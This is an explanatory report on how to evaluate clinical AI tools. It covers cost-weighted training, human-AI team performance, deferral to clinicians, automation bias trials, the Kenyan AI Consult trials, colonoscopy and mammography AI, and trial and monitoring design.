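Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a model learns to tell scans apart from how it learns what to answer given what it can tell. The weights give the model the right incentive when it chooses an answer. But they push most answers toward pneumonia, so telling scans apart often has very little effect on the answer, and therefore on the loss.

Suppose a model can't yet distinguish two equally large groups of scans. The table shows how much each loss would fall if it learned to, with weights of 99 to 1.

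| True risk of pneumonia in the two groups | Best answers under the weighted loss | Fall in ordinary loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 92% and 99% | 17% | 11% |
| 0.1% and 1.9% | 9% and 66% | 9% | 21% |

In the top row, the weights reduce the reward for learning, as the explanation requires. In the bottom row, where the groups lie on either side of the 1% threshold, the weights increase it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities, and that weighting might work better where early learning is very easy. Their theory therefore explains how weights can do harm, but a developer can't predict from it alone whether they will.

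Noise may also explain part of the result. Only about 0.3% of the training images, roughly 190 scans, showed pneumonia. Giving each of them 99 times the weight of the other images reduces the effective sample size from about 64,000 to about 3,500, so the model depends heavily on the quirks of a few images. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They reject it mainly because it would imply that unweighted models do better even without the adjustment. That objection is not decisive, because unadjusted answers don't account for the costs and would score badly however precise they were.

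Two applications are too few to establish a general rule. The models chose among many classes, and an earlier study by three members of the team found only a small effect when the choice was between pneumonia and no pneumonia. Many clinical tools make this kind of two-way choice. The final classifications also improved less than the loss did, and they didn't improve at all for enlarged hearts and infiltration. Other researchers cited in the paper had concluded that including the costs of errors in the decision matters more than also including them in training.

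A sensible default is to train without weights, check calibration on new patients, and apply the costs of errors afterwards. The hospital can then change the threshold, or use a different one for each patient, without retraining the model. If a supplier has already trained a model with known weights, the hospital can approximately recover the ordinary probabilities by dividing each of the model's probabilities by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

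Some software produces only a yes or no, so the developer has to account for the costs of errors before the output reaches the clinician. A small model that can't learn the whole task may do better if the loss gives more weight to the cases that matter most. When there are several diseases, one threshold is not enough because the harm of an error depends on which diseases are confused, and confusing two infections that need the same antibiotic does little harm. The developer should then choose the action with the highest expected utility. In all these cases, the developer can easily check whether including costs in training helps by training the model with and without them and comparing net benefit on held-out patients.

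### The most accurate model and the best team

A threshold determines what the system recommends, but a clinician usually decides what to do. The joint decision is what matters, and it can be poor even when the model is good. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

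Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show why the less accurate of two models can be the more useful. In their setting, a person either accepts the model's answer or works out their own. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and working it out costs λ points of effort. If the person is right with probability a, they should accept the model's answer when:

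model's confidence ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The cutoff is 75% for a doctor who is always right (a = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5. Both of the invented models below are calibrated.

| 100 cases | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74% on every case | 95% on 50 cases, 50% on the others |
| Accuracy | 74% | 72.5% |
| Answers the doctor accepts | 0 | 50 |
| Total utility | 50 | 70 |

Model C is more accurate, but the doctor redoes all its work. Model D halves the doctor's effort and makes few mistakes on the cases it handles.

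Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the expected utility of a simulated team, whose human member was a formula that never made a mistake. One of their datasets was 21,139 records for predicting deaths in hospital. On this dataset, training a linear model for the team rather than in the usual way raised expected utility from 0.694 to 0.760, but lowered the points the team actually earned from 0.800 to 0.765. A neural network showed the same pattern. The two measures differ because expected utility increases with confidence in a correct answer, whereas the points depend only on whether the decision was right and who made it. Training for the team therefore made its decisions slightly worse on the medical data.

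The training also ran into a problem like the one Autor and colleagues describe. A new model has low confidence in all its predictions, so the simulated doctor takes every case and small changes to the model don't affect the team's utility. Training therefore stalled until the researchers started from a model already trained for accuracy.

Later work is more encouraging. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) trained models together with a rule for when to ask a person, and found that this helps most when the model is too limited to learn the whole task. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) finds that no single model can fully keep people's trust by agreeing with them and also fully make up for their weaknesses. Switching between models specialised for each purpose raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model, even though each specialised model was less accurate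 than the standard one.

### Learning to defer

Instead of advising on every case, a system can decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a clinician. In learning to defer, developers train a second model, the rejector, to choose who decides. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal rule is to defer when:

P(clinician is right) − cost of the clinician's time > P(model is right)

The rejector has to learn where clinicians make mistakes, so its training data must include their answers as well as the correct ones. Researchers have mostly simulated the clinicians' answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by radiologists who worked both with and without AI suggestions. It also gave the rejector a third option, deferring to a radiologist who is shown the AI's suggestion.

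| Accuracy | First dataset (324 X-rays) | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists shown AI suggestions | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Best ordinary deferral | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Best deferral with optional suggestions | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On the first dataset, the best system deferred 38% of cases. For the other two datasets, Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the radiologists who saw its suggestions, so the first dataset is the important test, and its result is puzzling. For one of the best rejectors, the only input was which of 14 findings was in question, not the image, so it could only choose a reader for each finding. Ordinary deferral used the same information and gained nothing. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary deferral overfitted the small dataset, but that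 doesn't explain how such a simple rule gains five points. They had also pooled the radiologists' readings into one artificial expert, whereas a system in a hospital would defer to whoever is on duty. Other teams should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 97.5%.

Deferral saves time only if the system defers selectively. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave the rejector, which decides when to defer, information about the uncertainty of the diagnosis. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, this cut the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with no loss in F1 score. That score combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, a developer should replace the two probabilities in the deferral rule with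 expected utilities.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Passing a case to a clinician with the model's answer protects the patient only if the clinician can tell when the answer is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

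| | Suggestions without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the share of correct first choices in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points before adjustment. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of those cases. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited a muscle test that was not in the case.

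Bihorac points out that every physician took the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An American study from 2023 did make that comparison, and Bihorac reports that its 457 clinicians were 11.3 points less accurate with predictions from a biased model than they were unaided, and that showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used hardly helped.

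Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

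A developer should therefore ask how often clinicians will catch a model's errors as well as how often the model makes them. Suppose clinicians always accept correct advice. If a model is right 90% of the time and clinicians catch a fifth of its errors, 92% of their joint decisions are correct. If another model is right only 85% of the time but its errors are obvious enough for clinicians to catch four-fifths of them, 97% of joint decisions are correct. Training a language model to sound convincing could raise clinicians' ratings of its answers while making its errors harder to catch.

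Warnings about a model's reliability can improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the average verdict of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may share their natural errors, and they would then give a wrong suggestion a green light.

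There is only weak evidence that asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer is an effective safeguard. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American physicians in which reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that chance could explain. The order did affect the AI's answers, which included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges examined when the AI had seen the physician's list, compared with 3% when it went first. The AI's agreement with a doctor is therefore less reassuring if it had already seen the doctor's diagnoses. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

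All these experiments used staged cases or recordings, often with far more errors than a working system would make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the researchers checked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and it did little better than chance. They conclude that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. But similar notes could also mean that the chatbot's good suggestions had little influence on treatment.

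## Testing whether patients do better

Experiments with written cases can show whether clinicians reach the right diagnosis with an AI system, but they involve no real patients. To learn whether a system helps patients, researchers have to compare people treated with it and without it. Two studies in Kenya made this comparison for the same language-model tool. The first found fewer clinical errors with the tool, and the second tested whether it reduced treatment failures.

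Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still ignore the advice.

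### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report the first study in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the seven weeks after an initial month of training and adjustments.

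| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians saw treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39%. Among those reached, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group did not feel better, a difference that chance could explain.

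The tool changed the notes that the physicians rated. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The physicians also agreed poorly on whether a treatment contained an error (kappa 0.22). When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 13% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 might have favoured the AI group because a similar language model had guided those clinicians' notes.

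### The randomised trial

The second study began four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the interviewers nor the physicians knew who had used the tool.

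| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the event was less common with the tool. The physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans clearly higher in the AI group, but specific treatment decisions hardly changed. The two groups had similar rates of correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever and of new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect better notes rather than better treatment, although these comparisons included few patients.

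### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures show slightly more failures with the tool, an odds ratio of 1.08, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 suggests fewer. Such a reversal can occur when the two groups attend different clinics. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
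| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The combined rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group's patients went to the clinic with sicker people. The Kenyan groups were also spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the group without AI, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. The statistical model adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, so a single officer with many failures also had less influence than in the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues do not say which of these adjustments reversed the result.

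The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares more similar groups, though it depends more on assumptions. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent.

### No benefit, or too few events to see one

The trial's designers planned for a large effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. An approximate formula gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group:

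n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the tool. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to the planned effect and to a 23% reduction, which is about what the adjusted odds ratio suggests.

| Effect to detect | Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool | Patients needed in total |
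|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls by half | 2% | 1% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure falls by 23% | 2% | 1.54% | 25,800 |
| Hospital admission or death falls by 23% | 0.365% | 0.281% | 143,000 |

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the designers increased their sample size estimate by half. With the same increase, detecting a 23% fall in treatment failure would take about 39,000 patients, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

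In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gives a figure of about 139,000 people, which the article links to treatment failures. The trial report instead links its own figure, more than 100,000, to hospital admissions and deaths, and the last row of the table suggests that the report is right. A trial that counted treatment failures could be much smaller.

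The raw failure rates and the unchanged prescribing could be taken as evidence that the tool doesn't help patients. But many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningfully better clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

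The trial may have missed a benefit. The adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The comparison may also understate any benefit, because the two studies drew on the same small workforce and some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. In the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes. They may have kept those habits after losing access.

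Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. NPR describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer thought he had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the benefit of finding it early could take years to appear.

The trial suggests that the tool is unlikely to halve treatment failures, but it can't show whether the tool has a small benefit or none. A small benefit would be worthwhile because the language model cost only about four cents per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure would cost about $8 in model fees. At that price, running a larger trial would be better than abandoning the tool or assuming that it works.

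### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The tool can help only if clinicians act on good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

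In the first study, Penda's managers had worked hard to change this by coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The trial added no such incentives, so it measured the effect of offering the advice during ordinary work. If fully following every alert would prevent 40% of failures, but clinicians fully follow only a fifth of alerts and partial compliance achieves nothing, failures in the trial would fall by only 8%.

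Better compliance would not necessarily mean healthier patients, because the panel's view of the alerts is expert opinion. The rate of unresolved alerts is an even weaker measure of patient health. An alert clears when the revised record passes GPT-4o's check, and a clinician can sometimes get it to pass by rewording it.

### What a trial of GPT-4o says about later models

The last patient enrolled in July 2025, and the journal published the results almost a year later. Developers have replaced GPT-4o several times since enrollment ended, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time. A stronger model might find problems that GPT-4o missed. In the first study, for example, the tool failed to warn a clinician about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

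Even a better model would have no failures to prevent among patients who would recover anyway, such as those with a simple cold. Clinicians in the trial also ignored much advice that the panel considered sound. The trial's results do not show how well current models would perform, but a developer who expects them to do better should say which step will improve: finding the problem, persuading the clinician or changing what happens to the patient.

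### How a better measure can go with worse health

The trial's ratings improved, but its patient outcomes did not clearly change. A treatment can even harm patients overall while improving a measure that is associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the standard example is the trial of drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

A treatment can improve a measure without improving patient outcomes for several reasons. The measure may be a sign of good health but not a cause of it, so changing it doesn't help patients, who still risk the treatment's side effects. The measure may affect health, but the treatment may cause harm in another way. Or the treatment may improve the measure in patients for whom it makes little difference and worsen it in the few for whom it matters most.

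Invented figures for 1,000 clinic patients show how the last of these could affect an AI adviser. Patients with mild illness recover whatever the clinician does. Of those with serious illness, 10% die with a good treatment plan and 50% with a bad one.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases with a good plan | 600 of 900 | 800 of 900 |
| Serious cases with a good plan | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
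| All patients with a good plan | 680 | 860 |
| Deaths | 18 | 26 |

In both columns, patients with good plans die less often than patients with bad ones. The tool raises the number of good plans by a quarter, so researchers who rated a random sample of plans would report a success, even though eight more people die when the tool is used.

The Kenyan results show no sign of this. Korom and colleagues found no obvious trend in the tool's effect between mild and severe cases, and the AI group had slightly fewer admissions and deaths. Developers can run the same check by reporting ratings separately for the patients who could be harmed most.

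### Colonoscopy: more polyps, uncertain benefit

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, some of which could become cancer. Adenomas are the polyps of most concern. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

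The software often raises this rate. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients and found that several systems raised it, by 15% to 26% in the best-supported comparisons. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early trial in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites research comparing doctors, in which each additional percentage point in adenoma detection rate went with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing before the next colonoscopy. If the same held for adenomas that software finds, the rise in that early trial would prevent about 35% of these cancers. It may not hold, because a doctor who finds more adenomas may also clean the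 bowel more thoroughly and remove polyps more completely, which software that draws boxes on a screen does not do.

The type of adenoma matters too. Hsu and colleagues ran a randomised trial at four Taiwanese hospitals where adenoma detection was already high, and analysed 1,356 patients.

| | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Adenomas per patient | 1.41 | 1.20 |
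| Adenomas of 5 mm or less per patient | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Advanced adenomas per patient | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Patients told to return in 3 to 5 years | 10.4% | 7.2% |

About three-quarters of the extra adenomas were tiny. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, was nearly the same. Even so, more patients received an earlier date for their next colonoscopy, because American guidelines set the interval partly by the number of adenomas found.

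Other recent trials found even less improvement in adenoma detection. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, the rate was 34.5% with software and 32.9% without it. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* summarises a trial of 1,373 people in which the rates were 54.7% and 53.9%. But doctors in that trial found sessile serrated lesions in 9.0% of patients with the software and 6.0% without it. These flat growths are easy to miss and can also become cancer, so the adenoma rate could understate a benefit as well as exaggerate one.

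In the BMJ guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) drew on 44 randomised trials but found no direct evidence about cancer, so they simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years. The simulation suggested that computer aided detection had little or no effect on cancer or deaths from it. The panel made a weak recommendation against routine use because the benefits were small and uncertain, while many patients would face more colonoscopies.

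The American Gastroenterological Association reached a slightly different conclusion and made no recommendation for or against computer-aided detection. According to *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025), the software might prevent 11 cancers and two deaths among 10,000 people, while placing 635 more under intensive surveillance, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls adenoma detection an important surrogate outcome.

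Neither panel found that the software does more harm than good, so colonoscopy is not a proven case of the surrogate paradox, but the surrogate is not enough to show whether patients do better. Whether preventing one cancer justifies extra colonoscopies for 58 people depends on how they value each result, and the numbers themselves come from a simulation. A trial that counted cancers would have to be large and follow patients for years.

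### Mammography: which extra cancers matter

In breast screening, the number of interval cancers is a measure closer to what patients care about. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. A programme that finds more of the dangerous cancers early should have fewer interval cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software highlighted suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

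| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI screening was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening if it was unlikely to raise the rate by more than 20%. The top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, which just meets that standard. The confidence interval also includes no effect, so the trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction that the news site ecancer reported. It does provide good evidence that radiologists can do 44% less reading without a large rise in interval cancers.

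The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because finding harmless cancers also raises it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With AI it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women had all been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

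In MASAI, AI screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 must be either cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused illness. Following both groups through later screenings can separate the two, because the standard group's total will catch up only if the extra cancers were early finds.

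*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, treats the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors want to find such cancers early, but a cancer that would never have caused harm is also likely to be small and confined to the breast. The results for interval cancers are more encouraging, because the AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48). These counts are too small to settle whether patients do better, and none of the trial's analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

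Updating the software could also change which cancers it detects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which was used in the Swedish trial, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1%. The share barely changed for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0% before.

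### What clearance and payment reward

Few AI devices have even this much evidence. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and three had been tested for their effect on patient-centred outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

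The search relied on links between devices, trial registers and publications, so it may have missed some trials. Not every device needs a trial. If software only measures the size of a heart chamber faster than a technician does, showing that the measurement is accurate may be enough. Still, three is very few, and most of the colonoscopy trials would not have added to it because they counted adenomas.

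Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. For software that reads scans, the evidence is usually its accuracy on stored images with expert labels. The predicate may have been cleared in the same way, so a series of devices can reach hospitals without anyone testing whether any of them helps patients. Researchers have little reason to run such tests. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* summarises Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg's suggestion that research funding may favour novelty and performance figures over rigorous tests of clinical benefit.

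In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use after clearance, including how to detect declines. Such monitoring would help catch a model that no longer suits a hospital's patients. But measuring accuracy doesn't establish whether patients do better, because a model's AUC can rise while its patients are harmed.

Payment could give companies a more direct incentive to improve outcomes. In December 2025, Medicare announced ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year programme due to begin in July 2026. It pays organisations that use technology to manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. They receive the full amount only if enough patients reach measured targets, such as lower blood pressure or less pain, so a company whose software writes excellent notes but doesn't improve patients' health would lose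 part of its payment.

Some of these targets, such as pain, matter to patients in themselves, while others, such as blood pressure, are surrogates for outcomes that do. Blood pressure is a well-tested surrogate, since many trials have shown that lowering it with standard drugs prevents strokes. Unlike a trial, paying for improvement can reward organisations for changes their care didn't cause. People often enrol when their readings are unusually high, and some of those readings would fall without any treatment. An organisation could also earn more by recruiting patients who are easy to improve. To measure how much the care helped, Medicare has to compare these patients with similar people outside the programme.

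### Choosing an endpoint

The main outcome of a trial should be something the patient would notice and the tool could plausibly change. The trial should also count the harms the tool is most likely to cause.

| Tool | Measure that changes quickly | Patient outcome | Harm to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser in primary care | Physicians' ratings of notes | Unresolved illness, death | Wrong treatment, missed referrals |
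| Polyp detection | Adenomas found | Colorectal cancer, death from it | Extra colonoscopies, bleeding |
| AI-supported mammography | Cancers found | Death from breast cancer | Treatment of harmless cancers |

A surrogate is acceptable when earlier trials of similar treatments have shown that changing it changes the patient outcome by a predictable amount. The tool should also be unable to change the surrogate without changing the patient's health. Ratings of notes that the tool helped write are weaker surrogates for this reason, since the tool could raise them by improving only the writing.

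Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of their outcomes. In the first Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A trial that counted visits to other clinics as failures could therefore have rewarded needless prescriptions.

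### Choosing a sample size

The trial should be able to detect the smallest benefit that would justify using the tool, which may be much smaller than the benefit its developers hope for. If the outcome is rare, enrolling patients at higher risk helps more than almost anything else. By the same formula, detecting a drop in the risk of death from 10% to 7.5% takes about 4,000 patients. The trial of electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan could detect a reduction in deaths with about 16,000 people partly because roughly 4% of its hospital patients died within 90 days.

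When researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients, they multiply the sample size by:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ (rho) is how similar the results of one clinician's patients are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The Kenyan team assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. Doubling the patients per clinician to 180 would raise the design effect to 2, so the trial would gain only 50% more information, whereas doubling the number of clinicians would double the information. Researchers should also randomise within each clinic where they can, so that the raw and adjusted results are less likely to point in different directions.

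### Monitoring after adoption

Even a good trial tests one version of a tool in one group of hospitals. A hospital that adopts the tool should keep comparing outcomes with and without it, for example by introducing it on different wards in random order, or by leaving a small random share of clinicians without it while the benefit is uncertain. Either method gives better evidence than comparing outcomes before and after adoption.

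If outcomes don't improve, records of alerts, clinicians' responses and treatments can show where the benefit was lost. Penda ran AI Consult even for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, which let the company compare their alerts with those of clinicians who could. A hospital can use the same method to see how a new version's advice differs from the current one's before any clinician receives it. If the advice differs for many seriously ill patients, the new version needs its own trial, which could compare the two versions.

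Clinicians' own skills also need checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the decline, but a hospital can schedule some sessions without AI and track how clinicians perform in them over time.

Before the tool goes live, the hospital should write down which results would make it switch the tool off, who decides, and how soon. For a tool like AI Consult, the hospital might set a limit on deaths and missed referrals in the AI group compared with the others, and have a committee with no stake in the product check the figures every three months. Because these events are rare, three months of data will usually be too little to show a difference, so each check should cover all results since the start, and the limit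 should account for the repeated checks.
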